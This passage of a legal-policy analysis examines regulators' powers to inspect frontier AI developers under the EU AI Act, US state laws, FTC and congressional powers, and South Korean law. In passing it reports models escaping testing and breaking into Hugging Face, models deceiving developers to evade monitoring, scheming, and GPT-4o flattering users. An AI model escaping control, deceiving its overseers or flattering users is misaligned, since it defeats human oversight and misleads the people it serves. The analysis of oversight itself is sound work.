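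The Commission has a better argument if it starts from the models that a company sells. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. If a company tested a model carelessly and later released it, the Commission could treat the careless testing as a breach of that duty. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be weaker for a model that the company never released.

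OpenAI may also have weakened its position. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. A cautious company might notify a regulator without accepting that it had to, but the notification makes it more awkward for OpenAI to claim that the Act is irrelevant to the incident.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act can apply to a model before its release. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. On this reading, the Act does not cover developing and testing a model, but it starts to apply when the company puts the model to work internally, unless it does so only for scientific research. One reason is that "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for a company's "own use in the Union". The Act could therefore apply months before a release, since OpenAI, for example,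 had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Pistillo presents this as an open question, and there are good arguments on the other side. The phrase about a company's own use applies to AI systems, not models, and a developer whose engineers all work in California might not be using the system "in the Union". Recital 97, an explanatory note in the Act, also suggests that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as that use does not affect people's rights. Even if Pistillo is right, a model still in testing would be outside the Act, so the Commission would need to find out whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for their ordinary work when it escaped.

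The rule on interim measures allows the Commission to order a company to keep a model off the market, which suggests that the Commission believes it can act before a release. But the Commission wrote that rule, and the Commission cannot extend the Act by regulation. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the Commission has this power.

If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, a narrow reading of the Act would let the AI Office inspect only the weaker ones. The Office would then be in much the same position as the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq before 1991. The simplest solution would be to amend the Act to cover internal use expressly, as California's SB 53 does.

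### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary answer, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the AI Office seems to have avoided the CQC's mistake of relying on generalists.

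Forty people is still a small number. They have to follow several frontier developers that each release new models every few months, read replies to formal requests, and prepare cases that will stand up against well-paid lawyers. A full evaluation with access to weights could occupy a large part of the unit for weeks. Christoph considers the AI Office seriously short of resources and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Changes to the Act in 2026 gave the AI Office more to supervise, including many AI systems whose providers also built the underlying model.

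Outside help should make up for some of this. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate has become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to a Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But most panel members work in academia, and few are likely to be free for several weeks at short notice.

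In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company uses and how its models score in tests. These groups campaign for strict enforcement, so their call for more capacity is unsurprising, but their point about self-declaration is fair, because written answers are much harder to check than to request.

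### The four demands under Articles 91 and 92

The AI Office might hear, for example through its new whistleblower tool, that a developer has released a model over its testers' objections. The research exemption is less of an obstacle here because the model is on the market. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, the AI Office can ask how the company assessed that risk before release.

It could not enter the office unannounced under these articles. The entry power in Article 75a is part of a separate regime.

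The AI Office also could not insist on interviewing the testers, because Articles 91 and 92 contain no interview power. The company's authorised representatives or lawyers answer its questions. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards, but the company would presumably choose who attended, and a head of policy might describe the dispute quite differently from the people who lost it. The testers could contact the AI Office themselves, at some risk to their careers.

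Besides the documentation that the Act requires, the Commission can request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This should cover the messages and test records, including emails about a disputed risk assessment. But, as with any written demand, the AI Office would have to know what to ask for, and neither article mentions an order to preserve records in the meantime.

The AI Office would also have to connect the messages to a legal duty. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the Act "does not require any particular internal governance within the company". Managers may therefore overrule their testers without breaking the Act if they have properly assessed and mitigated the risks. An English hospital inspector can criticise bad leadership in itself, but the AI Office would have to show that it led to a breach, such as a poor risk assessment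 or an inadequate safeguard.

The AI Office is best equipped to examine the model. If the developer's answers were insufficient, or if the model might pose a systemic risk, the Office could demand the same access as the testers had, including to the weights, and run its own tests without the developer watching. It would have more difficulty obtaining a saved copy of the version that the testers objected to. The developer could argue that this copy never went on the market and so falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission could reply that it needs the copy to judge the risk assessment for the model that was released. The Commission's argument seems stronger, but it would not help if the developer had already deleted the copy.

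## On-site inspection of AI companies under EU law

Article 75a of the AI Act lets EU officials enter an AI company's offices, question its staff and copy its records. Articles 91 and 92 do not give them these powers. But Article 75a covers only premises in the EU, and it applies to AI systems such as chatbots, not to the models inside them. A frontier developer is therefore more likely to be inspected over how its product affects users than over how the company assessed the dangers of the underlying model.

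*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the article. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the AI Act began to apply.

### What inspectors may do

The AI Office may carry out any on-site or remote inspection that it needs to supervise the systems in its remit. During an inspection, its officials may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine books, data and other relevant material, whatever medium they are stored on;
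- copy records or take extracts;
- ask the company's representatives or staff for explanations, and record the answers;
- seal premises, books and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The AI Office can inspect a company without first opening a formal investigation. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, including one from a tester. It can bring outside experts, or ask a national authority to carry out the inspection under national law.

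Officials cannot force their way in alone. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help and, where appropriate, call the police.

Two other powers may be more useful at an AI company than entry. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also order the company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance, including files that staff outside the EU could delete. The best time to deliver an order is probably when the inspectors arrive, because sending it earlier would warn the company that they were coming.

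### Powers borrowed from product inspectors

Article 75a also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of national body that checks whether toys or machines meet EU rules. Most of these powers come from Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the general EU law on product checks. The AI Act adds two more for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment.

| Borrowed power | Source | Use at an AI developer |
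|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, technical specifications and data | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) | Obtain test records for a product |
| Inspect on site without notice | Article 14(4)(d) | Arrive before staff can prepare |
| Enter business premises to collect evidence | Article 14(4)(e) | Search for records that nobody thought to request |
| Obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them | Article 14(4)(j) | Test the product as an ordinary customer |
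| See the documentation and the training, validation and testing data | AI Act, Article 74(12) | Check how the company built a high-risk system |
| See the source code, if this is necessary and other checks have not been enough | AI Act, Article 74(13) | Examine a high-risk system more closely |

By making an inspector's account look like any other, the cover identity prevents a developer from giving the inspector a better-behaved version of its chatbot.

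Article 75a does not itself mention unannounced visits, but it relies on the provision of Regulation 2019/1020 that allows inspections without notice. A February 2026 draft by the Council of the European Union (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, included the words "announced or unannounced", but the final article does not. A company might argue that legislators left them out because they wanted inspectors to give notice, but this argument is weak because the final article still relies on that provision. Officials do not have to explain the purpose of their visit to the company until they conduct it. They must inform the national authority beforehand, but no minimum notice period applies.

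The AI Office cannot use the borrowed powers to avoid the limits in Article 75a. Under recital 33 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it may not rely on a general power to bypass the conditions attached to a more specific one. For example, it could not avoid the rules on judges by claiming to enter an office purely as a product inspector.

### Which companies and premises the power covers

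The AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of system, including AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, even if those systems meet the first of these tests. They also supervise most companies that build products on someone else's model. For example, a national authority would inspect a start-up that sells a recruitment tool running on OpenAI's model.

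The restriction to premises in the EU seriously limits inspections of American developers, whose European offices may hold little of the relevant evidence. French police had the same problem when they searched X's Paris office. The AI Office may also be able to visit a company's authorised representative in the EU, because the power covers "operators", and the Act's definition of that term, printed alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, includes authorised representatives. But a representative may have little more than the company's formal paperwork.

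Inspectors may also be able to read records stored on foreign servers. The article lets them examine data in any medium and does not require the data to be stored in the EU. If an employee in Dublin can open a message stored in California, an inspector in the Dublin office has a good argument for reading it. To prevent this, a developer could limit what its European staff can open, but that would be harder for staff who need the same files for their work.

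The article also allows "remote" inspections but does not define them. An official in Brussels could presumably examine a product through an online connection, wherever the servers were. The company would still have to provide that connection, and if it refused, the AI Office would have to rely on penalties.

### The rules that inspectors can already enforce

An inspection has to concern a duty that already applies. Many of the AI Act's most detailed requirements, including those on risk management and record-keeping, are for high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

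| Rule for AI systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
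| Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The extra time for marking AI-generated content does not apply to the other transparency rules, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements for them take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer that keeps rebuilding its products may therefore lose this exemption quickly.

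On-site inspection is probably best suited at present to enforcing the new ban on intimate images. The ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems that will foreseeably and reproducibly make them, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. To prove the second kind of breach, the AI Office would want to know what the company's staff had foreseen and which safeguards they had considered. A tester's email warning that users could easily get round a filter would be direct evidence.

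The ban would cover the kind of images people made with Grok in early 2026, although it did not apply then. Because Grok is part of X, a very large platform, the AI Office would be the responsible authority. A regulator investigating a similar case today could request the internal warnings and also look for them on site.

### Whether inspectors can look into a model's dangers

Article 75a probably does not let the AI Office inspect a developer's offices to enforce the systemic-risk duties. The Commission enforces those duties under Article 88, but the inspection power is only for supervising systems under Article 75(1). Recital 31 also treats the two responsibilities as separate.

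The Commission would be taking a risk if it used Article 75a to enter a company's premises over duties concerning the model behind a chatbot, because European courts expect a clear legal basis for such inspections. The Commission could argue that the AI Office supervises all duties "in relation to" the chatbot, including those concerning the model it runs on. But that reading would let the AI Office use Article 75a for nearly every popular model, leaving little need for separate powers under Articles 91 to 93.

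Inspectors may be able to enter a developer's office if its testers think that a chatbot deceives its users, but probably not if the testers think that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. This is odd, because the second danger is far greater and the same officials could be dealing with both complaints.

The escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic also mainly concern models, so the Commission may have to keep making written requests to find out how staff responded.

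Evidence from a lawful inspection of a product might still help in a case about a model. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purpose of the AI Act, but the Act includes the duties on models. If inspectors examining a chatbot's safeguards came across a message about a skipped test for systemic risk, they could probably follow it up with a formal request for information. But if they had inspected the chatbot as a pretext for investigating the model, the developer could rely on the *Deutsche Bahn* judgment to have the evidence excluded.

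The rules are stricter for moving evidence between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. According to recital 32, officials may use information obtained under one act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This may make companies more willing to cooperate, but two groups of Commission officials could end up asking X for the same documents.

### What a national judge may review

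The AI Office needs a judge's permission for an on-site inspection only where national law requires it. It can also apply for permission as a precaution, in case a company refuses entry. The judge must act promptly.

The judge checks that any use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do this, the judge can ask the AI Office to explain in detail why it suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company was involved. The judge cannot demand the AI Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

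These limits closely follow the *Roquette* judgment and also help keep a tester's identity secret. However, companies may have to admit inspectors and then wait a long time to learn whether the visit was lawful.

Routine visits may be difficult where national law requires a judge's permission. Article 75a does not require suspicion for every inspection, but a judge can ask for the grounds of suspicion and may not accept that an office is due for a visit. In those countries, inspections are likely to resemble raids on suspected cartels more than routine Care Quality Commission inspections.

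Legal privilege is another likely source of disputes. The Council's February draft barred the AI Office from demanding legally privileged documents or protected journalistic material, but Articles 75a to 75d contain no such clause. Recital 33 gives developers some protection by requiring the AI Office to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In competition cases, however, advice from outside lawyers is protected only if they can practise in Europe. If the same rule applies here, inspectors could read advice from a developer's law firm in San Francisco.

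### The price of obstruction

The maximum fine for defying an inspection decision is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, the same as for model providers. The maximum for giving false or incomplete information in reply to a request is only 1% or €7.5 million. This difference is unfortunate, since a misleading answer can do more damage than an open refusal, which at least shows the AI Office where to look.

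Unlike the rules for models, Article 75c clearly allows daily penalties for delay. The AI Office can use them to make a company admit inspectors or answer their questions completely. The maximum for each day is 5% of average daily income or turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion a year, or about €27 million a day, could owe roughly €1.4 million for each day it kept inspectors out.

A small daily penalty may not persuade a company to admit inspectors. In a 1987 competition case, Hoechst kept the Commission's inspectors out and paid 1,000 ECU a day (the ECU preceded the euro). The total of 55,000 ECU was trivial for one of Europe's largest chemical companies. Even €1.4 million a day might not persuade a developer that expected the documents to cost it far more. Holding out for 100 days would cost about €140 million, less than half the maximum fine for breaking most of the Act's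 rules. But the AI Office could also fine the developer for refusing, and a long standoff would be very public.

The AI Office can also recover its full costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules. This would help a small office pay for an expensive inspection, although it would get the money only after establishing a breach.

### How the Council rewrote the proposal

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025), defined the inspection power much more vaguely. It gave the AI Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority and left the details to a later implementing act. The Commission would have adopted that act and so defined its own enforcement powers, including its power to impose fines.

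The Council's negotiators wanted the details in the AI Act itself. The Council of the European Union's January note, *Omnibus VII* (2026), describes a first version of Article 75a and a new article on judicial permission. The drafters borrowed the wording from the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act (which regulates the largest technology platforms) and the law on product checks.

In February the negotiators expanded these provisions into five articles, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the AI Office could now choose whether to open an investigation when it had reasonable suspicions, instead of being required to, and compared the inspection powers to those in competition law. This discretion lets a small office concentrate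 on serious cases, but it also makes it easier to avoid awkward ones.

A third version in March added more of the exceptions that national authorities now have, such as those for border control and financial institutions. It also added time limits and rights of defence, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Member states' ambassadors adopted the Council's position on 13 March, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. The European Parliament wanted fewer exceptions, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI*, but the final law keeps most of the Council's list. The final law also includes the power to seal premises, which was not in the February draft.

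The Council's changes narrowed the power but also made it easier to defend in court. Because Parliament and the Council approved it, developers cannot claim that the European Commission gave itself this power, as they can about its interim orders on models.

Staffing is less settled, because the final law provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office without giving a number. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that supervising these systems and running a new EU scheme for trying out AI products would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. On-site inspections need people who can search a company's files quickly and understand what they find, and the AI Office needs many of the same people to evaluate models.

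### The four demands under Article 75a

In the test case, the regulator's options depend on why the testers objected. If they were worried about a systemic risk from the model, the AI Office would probably have to use its weaker powers under Articles 91 and 92. Flattery like that of the 2025 GPT-4o update would not easily justify an inspection either. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and OpenAI had not set out to make the model flatter people. The case for an inspection would be strongest if the testers had warned that a chatbot could easily produce banned images.

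In that case, inspectors could enter the developer's Dublin office unannounced, with a judge's permission if Irish law required it, but not its San Francisco head office, where the managers probably made the decision.

Inspectors could question any testers who worked in Dublin and record their answers. The article does not entitle them to hold these interviews in private, so the company might insist that its lawyer sit in. It also penalises the company for incomplete answers, which gives the company a reason to let its staff talk but does not clearly oblige a frightened tester to do so. Testers in California could refuse to take part, and a former employee would not count as "staff".

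A tester who complained to the AI Office beforehand would have some protection, because the company's right to see the evidence against it under negotiated terms does not cover confidential information. But the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach, so it could not promise to keep the tester's emails secret.

Article 75a adds most to the AI Office's other powers for obtaining the messages and test records. Officials could search for them on the spot without knowing in advance which channel the testers had used to complain, copy them and order the company to preserve the rest. If the company had cut off the Dublin office from those channels, officials could demand the records by formal decision, with daily penalties for delay.

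Officials could order access to the chatbot and an explanation of how it worked. The version the testers used would be as hard to obtain as it is under Articles 91 and 92, but a retention order should at least stop the company from deleting it during the dispute. If officials needed the weights, they would do better to use the separate power to evaluate models, but they would then have to follow two sets of procedures for one disputed release.

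## Frontier-model laws in the United States, South Korea and China

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. These laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of them lets an official enter an office, question an employee or test a model. The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can demand much more under older, general laws. South Korea lets officials enter an AI company's premises, and China requires companies to cooperate with inspections.

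### The federal reporting order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois law uses the same 10^26 threshold.

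Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supplies. Section 705 of the Act let the president inspect a company's records, premises and property and take sworn testimony, but the order asked only for reports. The government therefore had at least an argument for inspecting AI developers, though a developer would probably have replied that Congress wrote the Act to keep factories producing in wartime.

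President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He could do this alone, whereas repealing a statute would have required an act of Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have given officials more access to information than any of the state laws that followed. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following it. They could have redacted the published versions of the protocol and the auditor's report, but the state's attorney general could have seen the full text of either on request.

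This was a real but narrow power to obtain documents. It covered only two finished documents, which a company's lawyers would have read carefully before they were signed. A tester's objection would have reached the attorney general only if the auditor thought it worth including.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the next bill was "much narrower than its predecessor" and took "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

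### The state laws now on the books

That next bill was SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as both a safety measure and a boost for the industry.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year after California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois enacted its own law in July, which adds an annual audit.

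All three laws put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with a model above the 10^26 threshold and annual revenue of more than $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start dates | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for safety plans and audits |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
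| Normal deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
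| Right for officials to enter, interview staff or test a model | None | None | None |

The published safety plan, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework", matters to an inspector because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law in New York, California and Illinois. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company. If a company promises that its safety team must approve each release and then overrules the team, it may have broken the law. Companies therefore have a reason to promise very little.

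An early dispute in California was about such wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when another risk was also present, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. An official trying to settle such a dispute would want to know how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release, but SB 53 gives nobody a specific right to ask them.

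### Incident reports and retained records

The laws define a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that there may be few reports. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

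Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company could probably have argued that SB 53 did not require a report, unless the models had deceived it in the way the law describes. For an inspector, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline would have made no difference to OpenAI's argument.

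The summaries about internal use are more promising because they include unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But the company writes each summary from its own assessment, and officials have no express right to read that assessment.

Under the RAISE Act, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years. In most regulated trades, a business that must keep records must also show them to an inspector, as Joseph Burger, the Brooklyn junkyard owner, had to do. The RAISE Act imposes only the duty to keep them. An earlier version would have let the state attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the amendments removed this right. The retained text is still useful because a company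 cannot lawfully destroy it before a court or an attorney general demands it.

### What whistleblower protection can replace

SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities or their employer that a catastrophic risk endangers public health or safety, or of a violation of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety testers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

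For a regulator without the power to conduct interviews, this protection is the best substitute in the state laws. But the tester decides whether to speak, and a regulator who hears one side of a dispute cannot use this law to require the other side to respond. Many worrying disputes also fall outside the protection. A tester who thought a chatbot flattered vulnerable users would struggle to call this a catastrophic risk, and would have to rely on general employment law.

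Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar whistleblower protections and lets employees use an existing state hotline. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting workers, including former employees and independent contractors, who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

### New York's office in its financial regulator

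New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Alston & Bird notes that the department can now oversee large AI developers outside finance. The state's banking law lets the department send examiners into the banks it supervises, but the RAISE Act, which is part of the general business law, does not extend that power to AI companies.

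DIGIT has something like a register. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT decides what the statement must contain beyond the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It could conceivably use this discretion to ask about safety staff or unreleased models, but a court might not let it use a registration form to demand records more generally.

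The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The Act also does not let DIGIT refuse or revoke a registration, so DIGIT lacks the main advantage that licensing gives bank supervisors and the Care Quality Commission.

DIGIT can also make rules, including rules that require more reporting or more information after an incident. These could improve the information it receives without a new statute. The same power probably would not support a requirement for an AI "kill switch", which Hochul raised as a possibility in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), because the Act is mainly about disclosure and a kill switch would change how companies build their products.

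According to the headline, the office had just made its first full-time hire, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. By November it had opened its registration portal. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Letitia James, had also announced a separate enforcement unit and started hiring for it. That unit may prove more powerful than the office, because the attorney general already has general powers to investigate.

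In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety reports to other states. Small states would then not need to build their own offices. The other states would receive only information that New York already has.

### Auditors who see more than officials in Illinois

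Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor for an annual audit. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reasons for it, and assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview people, though this work would be hard to do well without talking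 to them.

State officials see less than the auditor does. The company sends them a redacted copy of the report and may still make redactions if they ask for access. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have read the whole report. The arrangement is also much weaker than Britain's skilled-person reports, because the company chooses the auditor without the regulator's approval and redacts what the state reads.

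The audit could still reveal that managers had overruled the safety team. If they skipped a review that the company's framework required, the auditor should report it. However, the report might come a year after the model's release, and it would cover compliance with the company's own framework. An auditor who found the framework itself to be poor would have no clear duty to say so.

### A federal bill that would demand the weights

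On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced a much tougher bill in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer of a model above the 10^26 threshold to take part.

On request, a developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needed. The bill says that this may include:

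- the model's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- detailed information about its training and design.

No company could release a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The programme would offer classified tests by teams as skilled as serious attackers. It would also study, among other things, whether models scheme against their developers.

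The bill would apply to models before release, because it covers any developer that has taken steps to begin a training run. This would avoid the EU's argument over models still being tested. The Department of Energy is a sensible choice because it runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of guarding secrets. But a government store of several companies' model weights would be a major target for spies, and the bill has no detailed rules for protecting it.

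The programme's weakness is that it deals almost entirely with the model. It gives officials no right of entry and no power to conduct interviews. They could try to obtain a tester's emails as "information necessary to carry out the program", but a company would answer that the listed examples are all technical. The programme also could not stop a company that had handed over everything from releasing a model that did badly in its tests.

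The bill was still a proposal in February 2026. It would end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It would also require the department to recommend, within 360 days, a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing.

### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI while passing no comparable law of its own. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE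 Act just over a week later.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs either a court or Congress to do it. New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal system by letting developers meet certain duties through equivalent federal rules. In Illinois, those rules would have to include independent audits.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. A bill that only overrides state laws now looks unlikely to pass. A federal safety law is more plausible than before, but Trump could veto it, so it would probably have to offer the industry something, most obviously relief from state laws. Its effect on inspection powers would depend on the details. A federal version of SB 53 with a broad override could leave officials with weaker powers than they have today if it also stopped state attorneys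 general from using their general powers on AI companies.

### General powers that officials have already used

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate most American companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release.

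The FTC's other tool is the civil investigative demand, which lets it require documents, physical items, written answers and sworn testimony when it is investigating a possible violation. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC asked, among other things, how the company assessed risks before releasing a new model. This is close to the central question of the test case, and the FTC asked it without any AI statute.

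However, the FTC must connect its questions to consumer protection. If a company publicly claimed that a model had passed its safety tests even though its testers had objected, the FTC could investigate the claim as deceptive. If the company had said nothing, the agency would have to argue that the release was unfair to consumers, which would be harder for a risk such as bioweapons. The FTC Act also gives officials "access" to the documents of a company under investigation, but in 1924 the Supreme Court held that this did not give them a right to look through all of a company's papers.

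State attorneys general have similar powers under consumer protection laws. In August 2025 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI, a chatbot company, over claims that their products offered mental health support. New Mexico sued Meta, and the company's internal messages about chatbots and children became public through the lawsuit.

OpenAI faced a different power because a charity controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring in 2025. They negotiated for more than a year and obtained safety commitments, including that a committee of the charity's board could halt the release of a model. This gave them influence over how OpenAI makes decisions, but they lack the same power over most of its competitors, which are ordinary companies.

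Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress might legislate, but they usually start with a letter. In August 2025 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta after Reuters published internal rules that had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. He asked for earlier drafts of the rules, safety reports and the names of the people responsible for the policy. In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight technology companies, several of which develop AI, but the subpoenas concerned foreign governments' pressure over online speech. It followed up in March with letters to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about government influence on AI models.

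After January 2027, a congressional subpoena may be the quickest federal way to get information from a frontier developer, because a committee does not need the president's signature to issue one. Enforcement is uncertain, however, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a company for defying Congress, and under Trump it may have little interest in helping Democratic committees. Politicians also tend to want hearings, and a frightened tester may be very reluctant to testify at one.

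### South Korea's visits to business premises

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand materials from an AI company and send officials to its offices to examine books, documents and other items. It can do so if it discovers or suspects certain violations, or receives a complaint. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the duties it can check include labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of very large models, and taking precautions with "high-impact" AI, a category that includes student assessment in schools.

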